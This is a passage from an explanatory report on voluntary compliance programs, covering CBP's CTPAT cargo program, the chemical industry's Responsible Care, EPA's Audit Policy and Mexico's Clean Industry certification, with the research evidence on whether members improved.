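In 2026, GAO compared CTPAT members with the rest of the cargo trade. CBP recorded about 215,000 security incidents in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, mostly seizures of counterfeit goods, drugs and other prohibited items. About 2,200 of these, or 1 percent, involved CTPAT members. About 4 percent of members, some 480, had at least one incident, and 160 of them had more than one.

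The 1 percent figure may make members look safer than they are. Express delivery companies, which handle large numbers of small parcels, accounted for 81 percent of all incidents. If none of the members' incidents involved express parcels, members accounted for about 5 percent of the rest.

CBP also finds less smuggling in cargo that it examines less often. Suppose that members brought in half of all cargo, that their cargo was as likely as other cargo to contain contraband, and that CBP examined their shipments three and a half to nine times less often. Members would then account for only 10 to 22 percent of seizures. The actual share seems to be even lower, which is weak evidence that members' cargo contains less contraband. But members' share of imports by value may be much larger than their share of shipments, and CBP's count omits incidents that its field offices found or that members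 reported themselves.

The data show more about how CBP treats members after an incident. Its guidance requires a formal analysis of every incident involving a member, but staff carried out 35 analyses in five years. The records show 166 suspensions and removals among the 480 members with incidents, or 35 percent, but GAO considered these records unreliable because about 30 appeared to be duplicates and others were missing. Officials said they prefer to help members correct problems before punishing them.

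One air carrier kept its benefits for two years despite a series of incidents. In September 2021, it was involved in a seizure of prescription medicine, and CBP staff noted, without giving a reason, that they would not analyze the incident. The carrier had 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. It had only three while suspended. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and it had another 76 by the end of September, including one on the day it returned. GAO found no record of further action against it in that period.

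This pattern would be expected if smugglers preferred a certified carrier, but GAO doesn't show that they did. Around that time, CBP began logging seizures of fentanyl ingredients and small trademark violations, and the yearly count for all members rose fourfold. The carrier's monthly rate after its return was more than eight times its rate before the suspension, so the change in logging probably doesn't explain all of the increase. The airline may also not have known what was in the goods it carried for its many customers.

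A smuggler can benefit from the program without joining it, by bribing a member's driver or hiding drugs in a member's truck, because the member's lower risk score makes an inspection less likely. When CBP began validating members a second time in 2007, it started with long-haul truckers on the Mexican route because of the risk of drug trafficking. Most of the suspensions and removals for which CBP recorded details involved drug smuggling, and most happened at the southwest border.

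CBP had not planned for the staff time these incidents would take, partly because officials didn't expect members to be involved in any. The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, accepted all six of GAO's recommendations in January 2026, including setting clear criteria for suspending members and goals for measuring the program's results. In 2005 and 2008, GAO had already asked for measures of whether members' security improved.

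## Membership without audits or expulsion: the chemical industry's Responsible Care

CBP visited importers before granting them the larger benefits. The US chemical industry's trade association, by contrast, ran a program called Responsible Care for more than a decade without requiring outside checks, and in that time it expelled no member for breaking the rules. Researchers know a good deal about the results because US law makes chemical plants report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to the program.

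### One reputation for a whole industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Shares in other chemical companies fell too, according to *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003). Between 1980 and 1990, the percentage of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry dropped from 30 to 14. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant told chemical companies apart. A company that had spent heavily on safety could therefore face protests and stricter rules because of another company's accident. Lenox compares this shared reputation to a fishery, which no user can protect alone from damage by the others.

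Drug makers did not have this problem. They had no such program and no plans for one, although a 1998 study estimated that side effects killed more than 100,000 Americans a year. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that patients notice when a medicine helps them, whereas chemical companies mostly sell to other manufacturers, so the public hears about the risks of chemicals but rarely sees the benefits.

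The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The association made the program a condition of membership for its roughly 180 firms, which produced most of the industry's output.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbors, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products after sale. They mostly set out what a firm had to put in place rather than the results it had to achieve. The pollution code called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

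Each year every member rated its own progress, and its chief executive signed the rating. At first the association set no deadline, and only a consultant who compiled the results saw how each firm was doing. From 1996 a board committee received the names of lagging firms and urged them to do more, and some reportedly left the association under the pressure. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm, but it relied on members' dues, and antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other.

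### Why a careless firm would join

King and Lenox compare membership to insurance. After an accident or in a lawsuit, a member can point out that it followed the industry's accepted practices. Membership also makes firms look alike. Without the program, each firm would have responded to public pressure in its own way, which might have shown outsiders which ones were serious.

Like insurance, membership is worth most to the firms most likely to need it. In an invented example, a careless firm expects to lose 60 a year to lawsuits and protests, and a careful one 15. If membership cuts these losses by a fifth, it is worth 12 to the careless firm and 3 to the careful one. If joining costs 5 in dues and paperwork, and nobody checks what members do, only the careless firm joins. Inspection relief has the same problem, but the industry's association, unlike a regulator, could not fine members that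 faked compliance.

Outsiders would soon stop respecting a club made up only of careless firms, so it needs some careful members too. The largest companies have a reason to join because they share the industry's reputation. Dow and DuPont have so much at stake in the public's opinion of chemicals that they gain from improving it even if other members do nothing. Their participation makes membership respectable, which benefits the careless members. Lenox suggests that small, clean firms might even harm their reputation by joining.

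### Dirtier firms joined, and didn't catch up

King and Lenox tested this with data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. The program had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. The emissions figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, EPA's database of the plants' yearly reports. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They calculated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

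In 1990, firms were more likely to be members if they were larger, concentrated on chemicals, or had names or brands that business students recognized. They were also more likely to be members if they were in dirtier branches of the industry or polluted more than similar firms in their own branch. Firms that joined later had much the same profile, except that they weren't especially well known.

Before 1990, the association's members cut their emissions about as fast as other firms. After the program began, non-members' yearly cuts grew by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest the program may have prompted larger cuts among non-members, perhaps because it drew critics' attention to them.

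King and Lenox also compared how firms' scores changed relative to similar plants. Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for permanent differences between firms. That test is weak because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left the program. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that Responsible Care didn't speed up members' progress than that it slowed them down.

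King and Lenox blame opportunism. Without penalties, the program was open to adverse selection, and members could also relax once they had joined, a problem known as *moral hazard*. The emissions data fit this account but can't show what managers intended. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported emissions more carefully, or because they employed fewer people for the same output, since King and Lenox measured a plant's size by its workforce.

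### What would members have polluted anyway?

Dirtier firms may find it harder to clean up, with or without a program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* uses *instruments* to separate this selection effect from the effect of membership. An instrument is something that makes a firm more or less likely to join but has no other connection with pollution at the plant. It works a little like a lottery for membership. If some firms join because of the instrument, researchers can compare plants whose firms were pushed to join with plants whose firms weren't, and the firms' own reasons for joining no longer distort the result.

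For firms with several plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the characteristics of the other plants. If local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, Dow may find it cheaper or more useful to join Responsible Care, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the program even though nothing has changed in Louisiana. For the full sample, which included single-plant firms, they used the share of plants in the same branch of industry that belonged to the program, and whether the firm had been in the trade association before the program existed.

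The method assumes that the push affects a plant's pollution only through membership. In the Dow example, this means engineers don't apply in Louisiana what they learn in New Jersey, which seems doubtful for a large chemical company. The error could run in either direction. Firms whose other plants faced strict federal rules on toxic air pollutants were more likely to join, so if their cleanups spread, members would look cleaner than the program made them. Firms with other plants in areas that failed federal air quality standards were less likely to join, so spreading cleanups there would make members look dirtier than the program made them. Trade association membership raises a similar worry, because a firm that was already paying for lobbying in the 1980s may have had a different attitude to pollution in the 1990s. The instruments passed the usual statistical tests, but as Gamper-Rabindran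 and Finger say, no test can prove that an instrument is valid.

The published version of their study, from 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimate that Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the program. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of reductions. Pollution relative to plant size rose by 15.1 percent.

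The size of this effect is less certain than it looks. In an earlier draft covering 2,735 plants, the main estimates were increases of 3 and 5 percent in pollution relative to plant size, neither distinguishable from zero. The draft's 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 2 percent decrease to a 12 percent increase, and the figure published later falls outside it. In both versions, the program did not lead members to make meaningful cuts in pollution.

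In the draft's estimates without the instruments, membership went with about 20 percent more pollution relative to plant size, and most of that gap seems to have come from the kind of firm that joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found that the program's effect was worse at cleaner plants than at dirtier ones. They suggest that the dirtier plants may have learned from other members or felt pressure from them, while the cleaner ones relied on membership instead of cutting pollution further.

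### Fewer accidents, at least at first

Responsible Care covered much more than emissions. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized member firms, all of which had begun auditing the safety of the carriers that transported their chemicals. Many of the people interviewed thought the program's whole purpose was to talk to the community. Members of Performance Track also favored outreach.

The program may also have prevented accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership significantly reduced work accidents. They used pollution rules as an instrument for membership, since these rules affect whether a firm joins but shouldn't affect its accident rate. The same two researchers also concluded that the program increased members' pollution.

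The difference may come from what firms already have reason to prevent. An explosion stops production, hurts the firm's own workers and gets on the news, so the firm wants to prevent one and other members have reasons to help. Slightly higher routine emissions attract little attention. If so, clubs without penalties work best on hazards that members already want to avoid.

The benefit doesn't seem to have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years and early members, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

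### Clubs that expelled members

Nash compares Responsible Care with a program run by the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them. The association suspended several firms that missed the deadline for their first self-assessment in 1992, though they later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three firms for refusing to take part in an outside review of their written policies. After members voted in 1998 to require onsite audits by an outside company, nine more firms lost their membership for refusing.

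Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, and distributors were tired of being audited separately by every supplier. They wanted one audit that all suppliers would accept, and a distributor without it risked losing business. So the distributors had reasons to accept audits even if they were no more public-spirited than the manufacturers. Nash thinks codes may work best when large companies impose them on their trading partners, because a manufacturer can stop dealing with a firm that fails.

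Lenox and Nash later compared four trade association programs, using a sample of more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. According to Lenox's summary, dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programs, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that didn't comply, unlike the less successful ones. Lenox doesn't name the programs in this summary, but the description of the less successful ones fits Responsible Care. Nash's chapter on four programs in the same industries ranks the distributors' program and the forest and paper companies' program highest for sanctions, because both associations could expel members. Responsible Care showed laggards' results to their peers, and the textile makers' program relied on peer pressure.

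Expulsion could produce this result even if an association rarely used it, because the threat would deter careless firms from applying. But four programs are too few to show that expulsion made the difference, because they also differed in industry and customers. Clean firms may also be more willing to set up a strict program.

An association may need outside help to make its threats credible. King and Lenox point to the US nuclear industry's safety body, which could turn to the federal regulator when a plant operator ignored it.

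### Outside certification

In the mid-1990s the chemical association offered members an optional review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked that a firm had a system for meeting the codes, but not whether the system worked, and the firm decided who could see the report. About half the members had been reviewed by July 2000. Li and colleagues report that in 1992 consumer campaigners tested members' openness by telephoning 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public. Of those plants, 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those that responded answered every question. When the campaigners repeated the test in 1998, a quarter of the plants were able and willing to provide the information.

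The association announced in 2002 that it would require members to get outside certification. Independent audits began in 2005, every member had to be certified by the end of 2007, and certificates last three years. Members can combine the audit with one for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems. The auditors visit a firm's headquarters and a sample of its plants, but they certify management systems, and the program sets no limits on plants' emissions.

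The change affected members but not other chemical firms, so researchers could compare the two groups to test its effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members' emissions before and after certification with those of non-members. They found no statistically discernible effect, and the result held under several assumptions. Li and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,460 plants and also found no significant effect, but accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

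Certification may also have come too late to matter much. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft of the emissions study, reports that laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the program's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. By then auditors were mostly confirming that firms had systems for doing what the law already required.

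King takes a more favorable view in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He writes that the industry responded to his and Lenox's criticism by changing the program's leadership, bringing in outside verification and designing a way to discipline members. He also cites research from 2005 in which members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. But that research appeared in the year compulsory certification began, so it can't show what certification achieved. King also reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the industry, which good publicity could have done without making plants safer.

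## The threat of enforcement behind the offer: EPA's Audit Policy

Members of Responsible Care rated their own progress, and their association could do little to a member with a poor rating. EPA's Audit Policy also relies on self-reporting, but EPA can inspect firms and fine them. Since December 1995, EPA has reduced or waived fines for firms that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. The policy saves a firm money only if EPA might have found the violation anyway, so the offer is worth more when enforcement is stronger.

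### When it pays to report

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the standard model of self-reporting in 1994. A firm has broken a rule and knows it. If it keeps quiet, the regulator finds out with probability p and fines it F, so silence costs pF on average. If it reports the violation, it pays a reduced fine R for certain. It will therefore report if

R ≤ pF.

Suppose a firm that has broken a rule faces a 20 percent chance of being caught and paying the full fine of $100,000. If it stays silent, it expects to pay $20,000, so it will report if the reduced fine is no more than that. A reduced fine of exactly $20,000 preserves deterrence, because a firm thinking of breaking the rule expects to pay $20,000 whether or not it plans to report.

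Self-reporting gives the regulator much more information. Suppose it oversees 1,000 plants, of which 100 break the rule, and an inspection always finds a violation. Without self-reporting, it inspects 200 plants a year and catches about 20 violators. With self-reporting, all 100 violators come forward, and it inspects 180 of the other 900 plants to keep the chance of inspection at 20 percent. It makes 20 fewer inspections, collects the same $2 million in fines and learns of 100 violations instead of 20.

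Those 180 inspections would find nothing, and an understaffed regulator might be tempted to stop them. If it did, firms would gradually stop reporting, rather than all at once, because they don't know the exact chance of being caught. Suppose their estimates are spread evenly from zero to twice the true chance, and the reduced fine stays at $20,000.

| True chance of being caught | Range of firms' estimates | Share of violators that report |
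| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0 to 60% | 67% |
| 20% | 0 to 40% | 50% |
| 15% | 0 to 30% | 33% |
| 10% | 0 to 20% | None |

The regulator could recover some of the lost reports by lowering the reduced fine, but this would not restore the lost deterrence. At a 10 percent chance of being caught, a reduced fine of $10,000 would again lead half the violators to report, but breaking the rule would cost a firm half as much as before. With no fine for reporting, every violator would come forward and pay only to correct the violation.

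Firms often have to search for their own violations, whereas Kaplow and Shavell assumed that firms already know about them. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico 2004) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to check 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas plants and sort through at least 4 million readings. Searching also creates evidence. An angry employee can pass an audit file to EPA, and a court can order the firm to hand it over.

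This can make it cheaper for a firm not to look for violations. Suppose EPA would find a violation 10 percent of the time if the firm didn't audit itself, but 30 percent of the time if an audit had documented it. With a fine of $100,000, the audit raises the expected fine from $10,000 to $30,000. In earlier theoretical work, Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed cutting the fine when a firm's own audit helped the regulator find the violation. Here, cutting it to $33,000 would leave the firm no worse off for having done the audit. Unlike EPA's policy, their solution doesn't require the firm to report anything.

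### EPA's terms

In the early 1990s several firms, including the brewer Coors in Colorado, told regulators that practices they had thought harmless were causing illegal emissions, and regulators fined them heavily. Companies asked for protection, and states began to provide it in 1993. Some created an audit privilege, which keeps a firm's audit documents out of court. Others gave firms immunity from penalties for violations they reported and corrected. By August 2001, 26 states had at least one of these protections. EPA thought the state laws were far too broad and threatened to take back the authority it had given those states to enforce federal rules.

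The Audit Policy was its narrower alternative. An EPA fine has two parts. The "economic benefit" part recovers what the firm saved or earned by breaking the rule, and the "gravity" part is the punishment. EPA removes the whole gravity part if the firm

- found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system, and not through monitoring that the law already required;
- reported it in writing within 21 days of discovery, before EPA or anyone else would probably have found it;
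- corrected it, usually within 60 days;
- took steps to prevent it from happening again, and cooperated with EPA.

A firm that found the violation some other way but met the other conditions gets a 75 percent reduction in the gravity part of the penalty. EPA also gives a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution.

EPA excludes violations similar to others that the plant committed in the past several years, breaches of a court order or settlement, and violations that caused serious harm or may have put people in imminent danger. Excluding repeat offenders keeps out some careless firms. Excluding dangerous violations is harder to defend, because a firm that finds a badly corroded tank can't count on relief for reporting it, and EPA would very much want that report. But firms might take less care if they could escape punishment for a serious hazard by reporting it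 at a late stage.

The policy is also only a guideline for how EPA staff use their discretion. A firm that reports a violation has no enforceable right to the reduction.

### Why firms reported unregistered batteries

EPA still collects the economic benefit a firm gained from its violation, so the reduced fine depends on the kind of violation. Let F be the full fine, x the share of it that is punishment, and p the chance of being caught. A firm that meets every condition pays F(1 − x), while a firm that doesn't report expects to pay pF. As Pfaff and Sanchirico show, reporting is therefore cheaper when x is greater than 1 − p. At a 20 percent chance of being caught, more than 80 percent of the fine has to be punishment, whatever the size of the fine.

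Failing to file a form saves a firm very little, so nearly the whole fine is punishment. Putting off a new pollution filter can save a lot. If a plant saved $400,000 by going without the filter and would face another $100,000 as punishment, only 20 percent of its fine is punishment, and reporting saves money only if the chance of being caught is above 80 percent. A firm without a systematic audit program has even less reason to report, because it must pay at least a quarter of the punishment even if it does. If its chance of being caught is below 25 percent, it saves money by keeping quiet about any violation. These calculations leave out other motives for reporting, such as honesty, fear of prosecution and a wish for EPA's goodwill.

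The disclosures fit this logic. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations in 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 with more than 20,000 that EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations but only 17 percent of those EPA found. Before any reduction, the average fine per violation was $5,674 for disclosed violations, against $17,800 in EPA's ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in cases that went to court.

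The telephone company GTE accounts for some of this. In March 1998 EPA publicized 600 violations that firms had disclosed at 314 sites, and 511 of them were GTE's failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. GTE had saved $52,264 by not reporting the batteries, and EPA excused it from $2.38 million in punishment, 98 percent of the total fine. By the formula, disclosing the violations was worthwhile for GTE if it thought its chance of being caught was more than about 2 percent.

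Pfaff and Sanchirico also considered other explanations. Paperwork violations may be cheaper for a firm to find than leaks. Admitting to an illegal discharge may help private citizens sue the firm, while a corrected reporting failure rarely supports a lawsuit. Some firms may have reported small violations to distract EPA from large ones. They couldn't tell from the data which explanation mattered most.

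The study didn't correct for self-selection, because its purpose was to measure what firms chose to disclose. However, EPA's inspectors mostly look for the violations they think matter, so the 17 percent figure doesn't show how common paperwork failures are among all violations. A firm that audits itself, fixes a leak and never tells EPA also appears in neither set of files, although it may have done just what EPA hoped. Still, EPA can learn little about whether a firm's valves are safe from a list of unregistered batteries, since a careless firm could report the batteries as easily as a careful one.

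### Which threats brought disclosures

If the model is right, firms should disclose more when they have reason to expect an inspection. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, tested this with a database of disclosures under the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if EPA had included them in a "compliance incentive program". In these programs EPA writes to firms in an industry or region, invites them to audit themselves and disclose, and often warns them that inspections will follow. In one such letter, EPA told small steel mills that this was their chance to comply before EPA and the states began inspecting them more often.

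*Turning Themselves In*, an earlier draft of the paper, found some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged disclosure, but none that state audit privilege laws did. It also found that larger facilities disclosed more. The immunity result fits the model because immunity reduces the penalties a firm faces for violations it reports. Audit privilege mainly protects the firm's documents, which matters less to a firm that is about to report the violation itself.

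Recently inspected plants may disclose more simply because they have more to disclose, since inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble. This is possible even though the inspection came before the disclosure. The incentive programs are better evidence that the threat of enforcement leads firms to disclose, because EPA chose whole industries, regions or types of activity rather than plants with bad records. But some firms may have responded because the letter told them about the policy rather than because it frightened them.

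Other studies had mixed results. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (Stretesky, 2006) found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions made companies more likely to use the policy, although large companies used it more than small ones. Stretesky and Gabriel (2005) compared companies that disclosed Clean Air Act violations with companies whose violations regulators had discovered, and found that those that disclosed were more likely to be in industries and regions with many inspections. *The Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* (Stafford, 2007) found that hazardous waste sites with frequent inspections were more likely to disclose. Companies may judge their risk by how often inspectors visit their industry as well as by their own last inspection, which would reconcile some of these results. Overall, the evidence favors the model, but less strongly than *Coerced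 Confessions* alone would suggest.

### Whether disclosers had fewer accidents

Disclosing a minor violation might still be a useful signal. Toffel and Short (2008), in their working paper *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, point out that most voluntary programs are too easy to join to reveal much about a firm. Using the Audit Policy is harder, because a firm has to run an audit system and admit to breaking the law. A firm with something serious to hide may not want to draw EPA's attention.

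EPA staff disagreed about how to interpret a firm's disclosure of a violation. One inspector told the researchers that she would be less suspicious of a firm that had disclosed one. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others.

Toffel and Short used records on facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. They matched each facility that disclosed a violation with non-disclosing facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections and violations and the same enforcement record in each of the two previous years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. They followed both groups for up to five years, counting inspections and "one-time releases", which are toxic emissions from abnormal events such as a ruptured tank. An earlier draft used the number of violations that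 inspectors found, but an inspector who thinks well of a firm may overlook a few. One-time releases don't depend on the inspector, although firms report those themselves as well.

After disclosing, facilities had 20 percent fewer one-time releases than the matched facilities, or about 0.35 fewer a year, from an average of 1.7 beforehand. They also had 17 percent fewer inspections, although EPA had never promised this. Both effects came from facilities with clean records, where inspectors had found no violations in the year of disclosure or the two years before. Their releases and inspections each fell by 23 percent. Among facilities with recent violations, releases fell by 7 percent, which could easily have been chance, and inspections didn't fall detectably.

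The study handles self-selection better than any of the VPP research. The matched facilities had similar regulatory histories, their number of releases had been changing at a similar rate in both groups before disclosure, and the method compares each facility with its own past. It can't rule out the effect of a change that nobody recorded. For example, a plant might hire a better environmental manager who both starts an audit and repairs the tanks, and the tanks would have improved without the Audit Policy. The evidence that clean facilities did better than the others is only moderately strong, since a gap that large in releases would appear by chance about 6 percent of the time. The abstract of the published article by Toffel and Short (2011) reports that disclosers improved and earned their lighter scrutiny, but doesn't mention a difference between clean and poor records.

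The 2008 results mean that regulators can't tell careful firms from careless ones by disclosure alone, because both kinds disclose. Regulators can learn something from a disclosure when the firm already has a clean record. EPA's inspectors seem to have treated disclosures this way, since they gave relief to the facilities that went on to have fewer accidents.

Stafford's findings from the hazardous waste data are less reassuring. Sites that disclosed were less likely to face an inspection afterwards, but the reduction was larger for sites with poor records than for those with good ones. Part of the reason may be that inspectors already rarely visited sites with good records and had few visits left to cut. Even so, the firms that value relief most get the most of it, which is the problem with inspection relief in the worked example. The two studies cover different laws and different inspectors,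 and either pattern may be typical.

### Watching firms and threatening them

Firms that disclose under the policy also promise to keep auditing themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data on Clean Air Act facilities from 1993 to 2003 to see when firms kept such promises. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and significantly less likely if they had poor compliance records. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

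The attention to competitors probably matters, because a firm that spends money on audits loses ground to rivals that don't, unless inspectors visit the rivals too. Chester Bowles's estimates for wartime price controls rested on the same idea.

A common objection to strict enforcement is that it destroys the cooperation that self-policing depends on. If managers expect every admission to lead to a fine, they will have lawyers decide what gets written down. The audit then becomes a way to limit liability, and employees learn not to mention problems. Other companies probably learned this lesson from the fines that followed voluntary reports like the one from Coors. *Virtue or Else*, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, quotes a Duke University law professor as saying that senior managers are more likely to support self-policing if the idea arises "organically" than "at gunpoint".

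The best evidence for this objection comes from Short and Toffel's own 2010 study, in which facilities were more likely to keep their promises if they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. They had earlier shown that EPA's warning letters brought in more disclosures, so the threats that increase participation in the program may also lower the quality of its members.

But this result could be a selection effect, because firms that promised freely may already have differed from those that promised under threat. Short and Toffel were asking which promises firms kept, so differences between firms that make promises and firms that don't can't explain it. A firm that volunteers before anyone threatens it was probably careful to begin with, while a warning letter also brings in firms that would rather have kept quiet. The threat may only have added firms that never had much goodwill,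 without reducing the goodwill of any firm.

If threats destroy goodwill, EPA should send fewer warning letters. If they only bring in reluctant firms, the letters are still worth sending, because those firms report and correct violations that EPA might never have found. But EPA should not treat their disclosures as a sign of care or inspect these firms less because of them.

Neither reading supports fewer inspections, since closely watched firms were more likely to keep their promises. In the worked example, the careless firm improved when outside inspections doubled. Both the 2008 and 2010 studies found poor results for firms with bad records, but the same two researchers wrote both and used overlapping data on the same law, so the second is only partly independent confirmation.

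### The policy in 2025 and 2026

The Audit Policy is still in force. According to the National Law Review, more than 10,000 organizations have used it since 1995 to disclose violations at nearly 28,000 facilities. Firms have submitted disclosures through an online portal since 2015, and EPA screens the more complicated category for criminal conduct and imminent hazards. The portal did not change the conditions for relief, according to *EPA Unveils Significant Changes to Its Audit Policy Procedures*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

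The mix of disclosures has changed somewhat. The law GTE broke, which requires firms to tell local authorities about hazardous substances, accounts for about 55 percent of the violations in the National Law Review's figures, down from 72 percent in Pfaff and Sanchirico's data. The Clean Air Act accounts for 17 percent, up from 0.2 percent. Firms may now be disclosing more serious problems, but a Clean Air Act violation can be as minor as a missing form.

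Since 2008, EPA has made a better offer to companies that have recently bought a plant. *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025) describes the current terms. New owners can negotiate an audit agreement with its own reporting schedule, and EPA may waive the penalty for the economic benefit of delayed spending. This removes much of the obstacle that Pfaff and Sanchirico identified, because the reduced fine falls close to zero even when the previous owner saved a lot of money on filters. It also does little harm to deterrence, since the new owner didn't break the rule. If EPA extended the same terms to everyone, polluters could keep what they had saved.

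In a memorandum of December 5, 2025, Craig Pritzlaff, the acting head of EPA's enforcement office, told staff to put "compliance first". The memorandum, *Reinforcing a Compliance First Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (2025), makes timely compliance the main aim of inspections, investigations and enforcement, and calls for the swiftest and most economical means of achieving it. The National Law Review reported that it encourages firms to audit themselves and report violations, and directs EPA staff to defer more to the states.

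Lawyers disagree about how much will change. K&L Gates' *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* (2026) calls the memorandum vague and notes that its exceptions cover most of EPA's conventional cases. EPA didn't create an audit privilege or change how it calculates penalties. Crowell & Moring's *Aligning with EPA's Compliance First Enforcement Policy* reports that some analysts expect the approach to weaken accountability.

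In the self-reporting model, weaker enforcement overall makes the Audit Policy less attractive. Suppose a firm that stays silent and gets caught now expects to settle quickly for $50,000 instead of paying a $100,000 fine. At a 20 percent chance of being caught, silence costs it $10,000 on average, so it will no longer report in exchange for a reduced fine of $20,000. If EPA also inspects less often, that average falls further. Careful firms also benefit less from the policy, because EPA has less enforcement to spare them.

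Two things could still encourage disclosure. Firms that kept quiet because they feared EPA would use their reports against them may now trust it more. Others may expect a stricter EPA later and want to settle old violations on good terms while they can. Butler Snow's *EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities* urges companies in Tennessee to consider disclosing while EPA's present approach lasts. Law firms have an interest in selling audits, but the reasoning is sound. It still relies on the threat of enforcement, in this case by a future administration.

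## Sending inspectors to the firms that stay out: Mexico's Clean Industry program

EPA's Audit Policy depends on the threat of inspection. A voluntary program can also strengthen that threat, as in the worked example, where the regulator used the inspections that members no longer needed on firms outside the program. This works even if no member becomes safer. The best evidence comes from Mexico, where two economists compared inspection records with satellite measurements of air pollution.

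### How a plant got its certificate

PROFEPA, Mexico's environmental enforcement agency, inspects factories and fines those that exceed legal emissions limits. It picks plants at random but gives large plants and plants in dirtier industries a higher chance of a visit. Its Clean Industry program started with government-owned plants in the early 1990s and opened to private firms around 1997.

*Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification* (Foster and Gutierrez, 2016) is the fullest account of the program. A plant that wanted a certificate hired a private auditor from PROFEPA's list. The auditor studied the plant's emissions and equipment and listed the repairs it needed to comply with the law. Once the plant met the standards, PROFEPA certified it and exempted it from random inspections for at least two years, though PROFEPA could still inspect it after a complaint. The number of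 certified plants rose from 228 in 2000, many of them owned by the state oil company, to 2,568 in 2007.

The certificate formally required only compliance with the law. The law limits emissions per unit of a plant's capacity, so a plant can comply by running its dirty machines less. But an auditor who looks at those machines will usually want the plant to replace them, which costs little at a plant with mostly clean equipment and a lot at one with mostly dirty equipment.

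Each plant paid its own auditor, who therefore had a reason to be lenient. Foster and Gutierrez acknowledge evidence of corruption among environmental auditors in India. They think corruption was less of a problem in Mexico because most of the auditors were large firms with reputations to protect, and rivals had an incentive to report a corrupt one. This is plausible, but they did not check the audits.

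### Why members don't have to improve

In Foster and Gutierrez's model, each plant picks the cheapest of three options:

- complying without a certificate, which costs C + d
- getting certified, which costs αC + βd + μ
- ignoring the rules, which costs P × M on average

C is the typical cost of compliance in the plant's industry, and d is the plant's own extra cost. P is the chance of an inspection, and M is the fine. The constants α, β and μ account for the price of the audit and new equipment, minus benefits such as easier credit. PROFEPA knows C but not d, so it can inspect some industries more than others but can't pick out the careless plants within an industry.

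Suppose an industry has 100 plants and complying costs each one C + d, where C is 20 and d, the plant's own cost, is spread evenly from 0 to 50. Certification costs 10 + 2d, the fine is 150, and PROFEPA makes 30 inspections a year. Without a program, ignoring the rules costs a plant 0.30 × 150 = 45 on average, so the 50 plants with d below 25 comply. With the program, the 20 plants with d below 10 get certificates, because certification costs them less than complying without it. All 20 were already complying, so their emissions don't change.

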